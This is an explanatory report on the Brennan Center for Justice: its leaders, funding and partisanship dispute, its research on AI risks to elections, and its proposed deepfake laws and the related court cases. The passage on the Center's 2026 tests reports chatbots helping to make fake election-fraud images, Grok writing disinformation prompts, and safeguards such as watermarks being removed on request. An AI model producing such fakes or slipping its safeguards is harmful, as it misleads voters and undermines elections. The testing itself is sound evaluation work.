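# The Brennan Center for Justice: its leadership and its work on AI, elections and surveillance

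## Who runs the Brennan Center and where AI fits in its work

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University (NYU) School of Law, with offices in New York and Washington, DC. It works mostly on voting rights, money in politics, the courts, criminal justice and the limits of presidential power. Since at least 2023 its staff have also written about artificial intelligence, usually where it affects one of those subjects, as when someone fabricates a video of a candidate or a government agency uses software to sift personal data.

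The Center is named after William J. Brennan Jr., who served on the US Supreme Court for 33 years and wrote 461 of its majority opinions. One of them, *Baker v. Carr*, is a source of the principle of "one person, one vote." Another, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, shields people who criticize public officials from most defamation suits, and it still limits what a legislature can do about false political speech, whether or not AI produced it. According to NYU Law's 2017 profile *A Powerhouse for Advocacy*, dozens of Brennan's former clerks helped found the Center and raised $5 million for its endowment. Brennan and six other current and former justices attended its inauguration at the Supreme Court in 1995. The Center's 2025 gala program, *Brennan Legacy Awards*, also lists the justice's family among the founders.

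The Center is tied to NYU more through people than through money. Law students work at the Center as interns and through a policy advocacy clinic. According to NYU Law, its professors held a third of the seats on the Center's board in 2017. The law school's current dean, Troy McKenzie, is a board member.

On its website, the Brennan Center describes itself as a think tank, an advocacy group and a communications hub. It combined these roles in its campaign against the SAVE Act, a bill that would in effect require Americans to produce a passport or birth certificate to register to vote. The Center's researchers found that at least 21 million citizens lack ready access to those documents. Its advocates then met with lawmakers and briefed congressional staff, while its communications team spread the message through digital ads and social media influencers. The bill passed the House in 2025 and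 stalled in the Senate. The Center credits its campaign, but that is hard to test because the Senate's 60-vote threshold would have been an obstacle anyway. In 2025 the Center and its allies also sued on behalf of the League of Women Voters over an executive order in which President Trump claimed new powers over elections, and a federal judge blocked parts of the order that October.

In 2017 the Brennan Center had just over 80 employees and an annual budget of $16 million. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 190 full-time employees, including 60 attorneys and 14 social scientists. The Center spent $57.6 million in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2025, about 72 percent of it on programs, and budgeted $66.6 million for fiscal 2026. It had net assets of $292.5 million, though most of that is in an endowment-like reserve or in funds for special long-term projects.

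The Center receives no money from NYU or from government and relies on about 40,000 donors. Individuals and family foundations supplied 77 percent of its operating support in fiscal 2025, and institutional foundations and corporations supplied 21 percent. Seven donors gave at a rate of $1 million a year or more, including Arnold Ventures and the Jerome L. Greene Foundation. The Center names no large AI developer among its donors, but some donors are anonymous.

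### The dispute over "nonpartisan"

The Center calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but conservative critics disagree. InfluenceWatch's *William J. Brennan Center for Justice*, an entry in the conservative Capital Research Center's online directory, describes the Brennan Center's positions as left-of-center and liberal. Its examples include eliminating the Electoral College, restricting political campaign speech and opposing the Trump administration. The entry also lists liberal funders, including George Soros's Open Society Institute and the MacArthur and Joyce foundations. MacArthur and Joyce are among the Center's donors for 2025.

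The Center's answer, so far as it gives one, is that it works with people across the political spectrum. In 2021 it worked with the conservative group R Street and others to organize the Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, which brings police and election officials together. It joined the libertarian Cato Institute in a brief against the use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport Venezuelans. Its first brief against President Trump's global tariffs supported a case that the conservative New Civil Liberties Alliance brought. In 2025 it added two former Justice Department leaders to its board, Vanita Gupta, who served under President Biden, and Peter Keisler, who served under President George W. Bush.

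This evidence only partly supports the label. The Center is not part of a political party, and some conservatives are willing to work with it on presidential power and election security. But much of its policy agenda is liberal. It wants a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations and unions to spend money on elections, and the allies it mentions in its campaign against the SAVE Act are civil rights and grassroots groups. The item on InfluenceWatch's list most relevant to AI is campaign speech, because a law on AI-made political ads would regulate that speech. People who distrust the Center on campaign finance therefore have reason to examine its AI proposals closely too.

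### Michael Waldman

Michael Waldman, a constitutional lawyer and a graduate of NYU School of Law, has been president of the Brennan Center since 2005. According to his biography on the center's website, he worked on policy coordination in the Clinton White House from 1993 to 1995 and then ran its speechwriting office until 1999. He wrote or edited nearly 2,000 speeches there, including four State of the Union addresses. In 2021 he served on the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court, which President Biden set up to study proposals for changing the Court. His books include histories of the Second Amendment and of the fight for voting rights, and *The Supermajority* (2023), a critique of the current Court.

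That background helps explain the Center's emphasis on publicity. Waldman told NYU Law in 2017 that "winning in the court of public opinion" was critical to winning in a court of law. He publishes much of his commentary in *The Briefing*, a weekly newsletter that the Center has expanded into a video podcast.

Waldman has written about AI, but it is not his main subject. Most of what the Center publishes on AI concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. It focuses especially on deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show someone saying or doing something they did not. In *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy*, Waldman (2024) cited a deepfake of the Arizona Republican Kari Lake to argue that government should do more to protect elections. That August he wrote that AI-fueled disinformation was becoming a major factor in the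 presidential race, then gave the rest of the newsletter to two colleagues, Tisler and Clapman (2024), who explained the problem in *Chatbots spread false information*. The Center was later more skeptical of such forecasts. In the introduction to *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, it called talk of 2024 as the first AI election "bold predictions."

Waldman's letter at the front of the 2025 annual report covers executive power, free elections and new ideas for reform, but does not mention AI.

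### Who leads the work on elections and surveillance

Two vice presidents divide most of the Center's work on democracy. Wendy Weiser, vice president for democracy, oversees voting rights, redistricting, the courts and the response to abuses of executive power. She is best known for automatic voter registration, under which the state registers eligible citizens when they deal with an agency such as the motor vehicle office, unless they decline. Her biography on the Brennan Center's website credits her with crafting and advancing the policy, which roughly half the states now use. The biography's long list of her publications includes none about AI, but the newest article on it dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the list is weak evidence that she hasn't written on the subject.

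Lawrence Norden, vice president for elections and government, is the senior figure most closely associated with AI. He has worked on election security and voting technology for about two decades. In an interview published as *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), he explained how AI entered that work. Election officials now face threats of violence that stem from false claims about elections, and AI supports some of those claims, but officials have also begun to use AI themselves. Norden treats AI as one part of the "information environment" in which officials have to run elections, alongside social media, the loss of traditional gatekeepers and false statements by the president. Shortly before the interview, he co-wrote a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation.

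Three directors work on elections and government under Norden:

- Daniel Weiner is a campaign finance lawyer. As his biography on the Brennan Center's website recounts, he was senior counsel to Ellen Weintraub, a member of the Federal Election Commission, including in 2013 when she chaired it. He and Norden wrote the Center's report on regulating deepfakes, which a history site later reposted under the names of Weiner and Norden. His experience is relevant because campaign finance law already makes political advertisers disclose who paid for an ad, and a label that tells viewers AI made the ad is a close relative.
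- Elizabeth Howard has taken the subject to state lawmakers. Howard, in *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, a set of slides for a joint hearing of two California legislative committees, walked through one scenario. A foreign adversary gathers public video of an election official, trains an AI system on it, and produces a deepfake in which the official gives voters false instructions. Her example was a deepfake of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state.
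- Gowri Ramachandran works on election security, the area in which Norden's team spends much of its time with local officials.

A separate team, Liberty and National Security, handles the Center's work on surveillance. Elizabeth Goitein and Faiza Patel are its senior directors, and Rachel Levinson-Waldman is its managing director. John Kowal, the vice president for program initiatives, guides the program from the executive team. The Center says the program's task is to rein in emergency powers and excessive secrecy, and to update privacy laws for new technologies.

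Goitein is best known for her work on emergency powers, the special authorities a president can use after declaring a national emergency. President Trump declared nine emergencies in 2025, a record by the Center's count. Goitein also works on surveillance law. Patel was early to write directly about AI. In *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, Patel (2023) argued that officials who use tools like ChatGPT to carry out book bans restrict too many books, which adds to the threat to free speech. Levinson-Waldman is known for her work on how police and federal agencies monitor social media. The whole team is concerned about data brokers, companies that collect personal data and sell it to buyers that include government agencies. AI makes large stores of such data easier to search and combine.

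The Center's leadership appears to have changed little since it published these titles in its annual report in 2026. Norden still held his post in August 2026. The Brennan Center's *Subscribe to The Briefing*, a sign-up page online in September, still listed Waldman as president, and the day after the midterm elections Waldman (2026), in *Turning an Election Result into Real Reform*, laid out what Congress and state legislatures should do next. The one notable arrival is Julian Zelizer, a Princeton historian. The Brennan Center (2026) announced in September that he would be its first scholar in residence and work on a project about American democracy from 1945 to 1974. Some biographies on the Brennan Center's website are out of date, so readers may find conflicting titles. One lists Norden as a senior director, the post he held before he became a vice president.

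### AI work without an AI program

The Brennan Center has no unit dedicated to AI. It lists three programs named Democracy, Justice, and Liberty and National Security, along with a fellows program and a strategic advocacy operation that covers the Washington office and communications. AI is also not among the six topics in its website's main menu, which range from voting to the Constitution.

The Center therefore files AI articles by subject. In November 2026 it ran a guest article about campaigns that use chatbots to talk with voters, Bayar (2026), *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, and filed it under voting and elections. It had put Patel's piece on book bans under the First Amendment. A few days after the guest article, the Center published a resource on AI itself, Ruppert (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, which follows AI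 legislation in Congress. The tracker is a familiar kind of work for the Center, which has published an annual roundup of state voting laws since 2011. Congress's actions also matter for the states, because a federal AI law could preempt, or override, state laws.

The Center's annual report for 2025 mentions AI once in more than 40 pages, as one of several topics at a conference for southern legislators that the Center held with Fisk University in Nashville. It doesn't mention the Center's *Agenda* on AI and democracy, which runs to about 30 pages before its endnotes. The Center plainly chose not to feature AI in what it showed its supporters. But the report is written for donors, and 2025 was a year of lawsuits over tariffs, troops in American cities and control of elections, so the lack of coverage doesn't mean the Center did no work on AI that year.

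This arrangement has the advantage that the people who write about deepfakes at the Center already know election law, and many of them know the officials who would have to respond to one. It probably also has a drawback, because the Center advertises expertise in law, social science, journalism and cybersecurity but does not claim a staff of AI researchers who could test what the systems can do. For some of its early work, the Center joined with a more technical partner, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. The Election Law Blog noted the start of a series of articles on AI and elections that the two were producing together.

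## What the Center says AI does to elections

*AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023), a written statement to a group of senators a year before the 2024 presidential election, listed ways AI could damage American elections. Norden pointed to a deepfake of a candidate for mayor of Chicago, and to AI-made content that had "possibly" skewed a national election in Slovakia. He expected more such incidents, along with large amounts of false text and stronger cyberattacks. But he ended with the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of threats that mostly exist already.

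In its *Agenda* of February 2025, the Brennan Center reviewed how AI was used in the 2024 election. Campaigns had put deepfakes in misleading ads, activists had used AI to support voter suppression, and foreign governments had filled copycat news sites with what looked like AI-written stories. Election officials had tried AI too, mostly to draft social media posts and give voters basic information. On whether people had overhyped the danger, the Center answered "yes and no." It said that the worst cases had not happened and that it would be a stretch to claim AI had transformed the election, but it expected these experiments to become routine within a few years.

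Norden's statements in 2026 are more mixed. In April he told House Democrats about federal cuts to election security, and mentioned AI mainly as a reason the cuts were more dangerous. In August he reported that chatbots had done better than he feared at rejecting conspiracy theories. He sounded more worried again a month later in *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris 2026), which described how easily users could get around the election safeguards of six popular models.

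### False voting instructions and impersonated officials

The best-documented case of AI-made voter suppression is a robocall that New Hampshire voters received just before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. A cloned voice of President Biden urged them to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes the call as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. By December, the political consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The case doesn't show how many people the call kept from voting.

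Other versions of this threat come from training scenarios. In the slides Howard showed California legislators, false drop box locations spread through a large WhatsApp group and reach many Latino voters. In another scenario, a fake post from an election office warns that immigration agents may detain people without citizenship papers near the polls. The post includes a copy of the office's website whose address ends in .com instead of .gov. Such addresses are easy to get. The security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new web domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Many of those sites may be harmless, and the count doesn't show whether anyone used AI to build them.

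Howard's deepfake of Arizona's Adrian Fontes also came from training. Fontes helped make it for a statewide tabletop exercise, in which officials rehearse their response to an invented emergency. It shows what such a video would look like, though a real attacker would not have his help. Howard's slides also cover impersonation aimed at staff, in which a cloned voice leaves election workers a voicemail claiming that a court has ordered the polls to stay open an extra hour. Workers could expose the fake by calling to check, if they have been told to do so.

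### Wrong answers from chatbots

A chatbot can mislead voters without anyone intending it. After Biden left the race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, told users that Vice President Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states, including Michigan and Pennsylvania (Axios, *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say*, 2024). The claim was false because the Democrats had not yet formally nominated anyone, as the Brennan Center explained that August.

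Five secretaries of state complained to Musk that Grok had repeated the error for 10 days and that screenshots and posts had spread it well beyond X's paying subscribers, to millions of people, according to Fortune (2024). X then added a link to an official voting site. The Center contrasted X's slow response with that of companies whose chatbots already sent questions about voting to nonpartisan sources. Ramachandran, the Center's election security director, called that practice "a great improvement" in an interview with The American Prospect (2024). Nobody has shown that Grok's error changed how anyone voted, but it remains the Center's clearest example of a chatbot spreading a false claim about an election and a company taking more than a week to fix it.

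By 2026 the Center had begun running its own tests. Between February and August its staff posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put claims from real election deniers to six chatbots. All six disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. Norden told Hendrix that he had expected the chatbots to give in, since they tend to agree with their users.

They were much less reliable on details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some links were broken because the Trump administration had taken down the government pages they led to.

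Outside tests found a similar pattern. The research company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four major chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots handled them well, though some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable. Chatbots therefore seem fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods, but voters who ask where to vote need accurate details, and the Center's study did not test questions of that kind.

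Bayar warned that the chatbots campaigns now run could also give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse.

### Fake images and the companies' pledges

The Center's 2026 study also tested how readily AI tools would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Staff first asked chatbots how to make such material convincing, and all of them helped. Staff then asked for 100 ready-to-use prompts for image and video generators. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts and noted that its rules did not forbid election disinformation. Every generator tested then produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

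Some safeguards were easy to undo. One version of ChatGPT would create a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. In a scene of ballot tampering, Runway's video tool replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back. Most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-made images, sometimes including their own.

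The Center repeated the image tests in October. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reported that ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, and that its fast version no longer produced a realistic memo. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The Center published these results as Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. That title is somewhat broader than the changes Ahmed described, since two tools got worse and one got better. The tests measure what the tools will make, rather than how often people use them this way.

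In February 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among 27 companies that signed an accord in Munich. Its eight commitments included developing watermarks, detecting deceptive election content and telling the public about their progress. Norden told Governing that year that the pledges would slow the deceptive use of AI but not "save" the election from it. He wanted progress reports at least every quarter.

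A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the promises with what the companies had reported to a senator, the accord's website and the Center. About 85 percent of the companies answered the senator, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments. Google gave specifics, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X said little more than that its safety teams "remain alert." The Center accepted every claim as reported because the accord gave outsiders no way to check. It concluded that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. Its 2026 tests are stronger evidence for that conclusion than this comparison, because they examined the products instead of the companies' reports.

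### Attacks on election offices

AI can help an attacker break into an election office by making a false message look genuine. In one of Howard's scenarios, staff receive emails that seem to come from the secretary of state or the Department of Homeland Security and tell them to set up two-factor authentication for the state election system. An employee who follows the instructions gives the attacker a password. The attacker uses AI to combine stolen databases with details from social media so that the emails sound local and personal.

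AI can also overwhelm an election office without breaking into it. Callers using names from the real voter roll can ask ordinary questions until the phone lines jam, or someone can file dozens of public records requests, each worded differently enough to need its own reply.

There is some evidence of such attacks. The R Street Institute reported that AI-assisted attacks that flood election websites with traffic rose significantly before the 2024 election. It also reported that phishing had breached both presidential campaigns, but didn't say that AI had written the messages. In June 2025 hackers replaced candidates' photos on an Arizona state website with images of Ayatollah Khomeini. Norden has cited that attack without linking it to AI.

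However, the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (July 2026) found no evidence that a foreign government had ever affected US voting machines or vote counting. Nearly every state, with Louisiana the main exception, now keeps a paper record of each vote, which officials can use to check a suspicious count.

### Foreign influence and the "liar's dividend"

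Foreign governments have clearly adopted generative AI. The Center says their operations used it in 2024 to make deepfakes and to write fake news articles and posts for automated accounts. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler 2026) uses threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors to describe how those tactics were changing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. But this evidence comes largely from detected operations, and it shows what they produced and where it was published, not whether it affected voters.

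Norden's 2023 statement also described the "liar's dividend," the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made. The evidence for this effect is thinner. In 2024 Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for damaging online comments that reporters had traced to him. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible." The Center's tests bear on the problem only indirectly, because the failures it highlighted involved chatbots mistaking fakes for real material, while the liar's dividend depends on people mistaking real material for fake. Still, voters have no quick way to check a politician's denial if they can't rely on a chatbot to recognize a fake.

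### What election officials report, and what the Center tells them to do

*Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports the results of the Brennan Center's annual survey of local election officials, which 834 officials answered between January 27 and February 26. Sixteen percent used AI in their work, twice the share in 2025, mostly for routine jobs like press releases and graphics. Sixty-three percent worried that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74 percent said the same of false information online. The share who wanted government guidance on using AI rose from 31 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2026. These figures don't show how many offices have faced an AI-assisted attack.

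The Center's advice to election offices, put together from its statements since 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. Fix basic security first. In an October 2023 brief the Brennan Center told offices and their vendors to adopt the practices that experts had urged for over a decade. R Street agrees that strong passwords, multifactor authentication and care with links still work well, whatever technology the attacker used.
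2. Give the public a way to recognize real messages, such as digital markers in official documents and verified social media accounts.
3. Train workers to expect AI-made messages, and rehearse emergencies with police and state technology staff.
4. Teach voters about AI before the election.
5. Join a network that shares warnings about threats across state lines.
6. When the office uses AI itself, keep a person in charge of reviewing its decisions, and audit any tool that checks signatures or flags voters for removal.

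Much of this depended on federal help. The Center wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems, to test the digital markers and supply security advisers. CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024. In *Defending Democracy*, Norden (2026) told House Democrats that the Trump administration has since cut those services and pushed out the experts who ran them. The administration also ended funding for the national network through which election offices shared warnings, and closed or scaled back units that tracked foreign influence.

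The Center now directs officials to their states instead. Norden recommended working groups of state agencies and paid membership in a surviving information-sharing network. At least 13 states had bought membership for all their local governments. But in the 2026 survey, 75 percent of officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the cuts, and only 6 percent said the response had fully replaced what they lost. States also can't collect foreign intelligence. Restoring the money might not be enough, because many officials no longer trust federal agencies. After the 2025 hack in Arizona, Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office had lost confidence in it.

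### The 2026 midterms and the case for calm

The clearest change in 2026 was in political advertising. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 220 AI-generated ads with more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project said its count was almost certainly low. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described one ad in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughs at cards reading "Death to America." Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Norden had correctly warned in 2023 that campaigns would use deceptive AI content.

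There was less evidence of the more dramatic dangers. On the morning of Election Day, America 2.0's live tracker, *Election 2026* (2026), reported that nobody had shown that any vote had been altered. It described the most serious pressures as coming from federal officials, including Justice Department demands for ballots, rather than from AI. The ad count and this assessment both predate the results, so neither can establish whether AI affected the outcome.

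Skeptics doubt that AI could have had much effect. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argued that commentators had overestimated AI's influence because they overestimated persuasion in general. Party loyalty and identity shape most votes long before a campaign begins, and making fakes easier to produce does not make people pay attention to them or believe them. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

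R Street judged 2024 similarly and thought the public's skepticism had held up well. It considers AI unlikely to meaningfully affect results and prefers rebuttal to regulation, but it warned that better tools could make 2026 worse.

These are strong arguments against the idea that deepfakes swing elections, and the Center has acknowledged that there is no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing a major result. They also count against one of Norden's 2023 forecasts, that AI might learn to read voters' emotions and talk them out of voting. They are weaker against concerns about false voting instructions or phishing. A voter given the wrong polling place can lose a vote without changing any political belief, and a hacker may need to fool only one employee. The Center's narrower claim, that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper and easier to repeat, therefore holds up better than its early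 warnings of broad disruption.

The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Simon and Altay worry that attention to AI distracts from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, both of which the Center worked on long before it wrote about AI.

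## Its proposals for laws on deepfakes and AI

The Brennan Center wants labels on most political deepfakes and bans on only a few. Weiner and Norden proposed this in December 2023, and the Center's *Agenda* of February 2025 extended it to chatbots and AI developers. Since then, judges have ruled against both state labeling laws and state bans, including a law that closely resembles the narrow ban the Center favors.

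### What to ban and what to label

Weiner and Norden started from the principle that American law does not let the government ban a lie merely because it is a lie. It has to identify some further harm and fit the rule to that harm. Weiner and Norden thought that keeping voters informed about their choices and protecting the voting process itself were strong enough goals to justify new rules. They were more cautious about rules to protect candidates' reputations, partly because defamation law already offers some protection.

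The Brennan Center's proposed rules would apply to images, audio and video that convincingly show events or statements that never happened. They would apply regardless of technique, so an edited photograph can count even if it was made without AI. They would not cover making an opponent look sinister or adding a synthetic background, because a rule broad enough to cover them would be hard to defend in court.

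Weiner and Norden were firmest about banning content that purposely misleads people about where, when or how to vote. They would also ban fake scenes of fraud or other crimes meant to cast doubt on an election, though they were less sure of the legal grounds for this. Both bans would apply to anyone, whether or not any payment was involved. They also saw a case for banning some deepfakes that campaigns make of their opponents, but thought broader bans of that kind should apply only shortly before an election. Texas limited its ban to the 30 days before an election, and Minnesota to the 90 days before.

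A disclosure rule would cover the rest of the fake content in paid campaign ads. It would apply to candidates, political action committees (PACs) and anyone else who pays for ads that urge a vote or show a candidate close to an election, but mostly not to ordinary people who post their political views. The Center suggests the label "This video has been manipulated."

The ban would apply only to people who intend to mislead voters or undermine the election, while the labeling requirement would depend mainly on whether a reasonable viewer would take the content as real. News coverage, parody and satire would be exempt, although the *Agenda* said only that there could be a case for exempting some humor.

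Weiner and Norden preferred labels for most content because courts usually treat disclosure requirements more leniently than bans. They knew that viewers overlook labels, that people can edit them out, and that online platforms may show an ad to a small audience with little human review. The election law scholar Rick Hasen noted in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* (2023) that their proposal echoed many recommendations in his book *Cheap Speech*.

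### What the 2025 *Agenda* added

The biggest addition is a legal duty for companies that build AI tools to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to voters and elections. Nearly all deepfake laws target the person who makes or spreads the fake. Someone who used an image generator to fake a ballot-stuffing scene could be liable, but the generator's developer would not be. Under the Center's proposal, attorneys general and affected people could sue the developer if, for example, its tool produced deceptive deepfakes of candidates without a watermark shortly before an election. The Center left open how much care would be enough, which is probably the hardest part of such a law to write.

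A related proposal concerns Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a company whose own chatbot writes a false statement. The Center thinks there is a strong argument that it does not, and wants Congress to consider passing a law that says so.

The *Agenda* also has two proposals against voter suppression. One would ban knowingly spreading certain deepfakes in the 60 days before an election in order to keep people from voting. It would cover fake scenes of broken voting machines, blocked polling places and election workers turning voters away. The other is the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, a bill in Congress that would ban knowingly making false statements in any medium about the time, place or manner of a federal election during the same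 60 days. The Center would amend the bill to cover developers who build a tool for suppressing votes, even if nobody can prove they knew a particular claim was false.

Other proposals would require:

- campaigns, parties and PACs to label their chatbots and any social media bots that pose as people
- AI developers to disclose the sources of their training data
- large AI, social media and search companies to report every quarter on matters such as how many political deepfakes they found and how many election prompts they blocked
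- callers to get specific consent before making AI-generated political robocalls to mobile phones

One of the Center's proposals would let agencies disregard public comments when compelling evidence shows that bots or impostors sent them, while still counting comments that real people wrote with AI's help. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) more than a million fake comments about internet regulation, and investigators caught the scheme partly because the comments looked so alike. Generative AI could make each comment different, which would make a similar scheme harder to detect.

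### The Kari Lake video under each rule

Waldman (2024), in *Fake Lake Shows Real AI Risk*, described a minute-long deepfake in which Kari Lake, then running for the Senate in Arizona, appears to praise the Arizona Agenda, a local news site. Halfway through, the video reveals that it is fake. The site made it to show readers how convincing the technology had become.

Minnesota has one of the broader prohibitions. As passed in 2023, the law makes it a crime to share a deepfake that the sharer knows, or should know, is fake. It applies only within 90 days before an election, when the person shown did not consent and the sharer means to influence the election. The text appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

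The Lake video would probably have been legal under that law. The site knew it was fake and presumably did not have Lake's consent, but it published the video in March, more than four months before Arizona's primary, and its purpose was to warn people. The video's legality would be much less clear if a rival campaign had posted it in July without the part revealing that it was fake. Even that clip would be legal under the Center's narrower ban, because it contains nothing about how to vote and no fake evidence of fraud.

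A disclosure rule on the Center's model would not cover the original video either, since a news site made it and nobody ran it as a campaign ad. If a PAC paid to run it in October, the PAC would have to label it, and the reveal halfway through might not be enough. Weiner and Norden described fake audio clips from Slovakia in which the disclaimer came 15 seconds into a 20-second recording, so anyone who stopped listening before then missed it.

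Suppose that a week before the November election, the fake Lake tells her supporters to vote on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Anyone who made or shared the video to keep people from voting would break the Center's proposed ban. A voter who shared it believing the date was right would not, because the ban requires knowledge and intent. The Arizona Agenda would not break it either if it made the video as a warning and included the correct date.

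A label would do much less good here. From "This video has been manipulated," voters would learn that Lake did not say those words, but not that the date is wrong. A plain text message with the same false date could do the same harm without AI. *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* (Perault and Brennen, 2023) found little evidence that disclaimers and watermarks would prevent the harms of AI in political ads, and advised lawmakers to target electoral harms instead of technologies. This example supports that advice, which the Deceptive Practices Act fits better than the Center's deepfake rules do.

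### How many states have laws

In mid-2024, 19 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*. The best recent figure is about 28 as of March 2026, including laws that courts have since limited. That is 50 minus the 17 states with only pending bills and the five with no action in Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026). The figure is approximate because Intelligibberish is an anonymous site.

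The Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws* explains that most state proposals let people publish a political deepfake if they label it. The Center welcomed how quickly states acted, but not all of the laws they passed. A 2024 NBC report, drawing on an analysis by Norden, found that most of the laws were broad enough to face serious trouble in court, while a few were so narrow that they were easy to evade.

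### The First Amendment cases

The main objection to these laws is that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and much of that protection extends to false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and does so by the least restrictive means.

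California's AB 2839 failed in court. The case began when Christopher Kohls used an AI-generated voice to make a mock campaign ad in which Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled it parody, but Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal and soon signed two deepfake bills, including AB 2839. The law banned deceptive content likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. It allowed satire containing such content only with a prominent label.

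The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in acting, but held in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the law restricted far too much speech. It discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even without being harmed. The law was also vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video. California had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation would be inadequate.

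His reasoning on labels matters just as much for the Center, which also models its labels on campaign finance disclosure. California argued that courts should judge its label for satire by the gentler standard they use for such disclosure, but the judge applied strict scrutiny. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." In many of the plaintiffs' videos, the label would have filled the screen.

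The order protects only Kohls and the other two plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Earlier that month, the same judge had struck down the companion law, AB 2655, as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. AB 2655 required large platforms to label or remove some political deepfakes, and the judge held that Section 230 overrode it. California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. The challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a regularly updated page by Kohls's lawyers.

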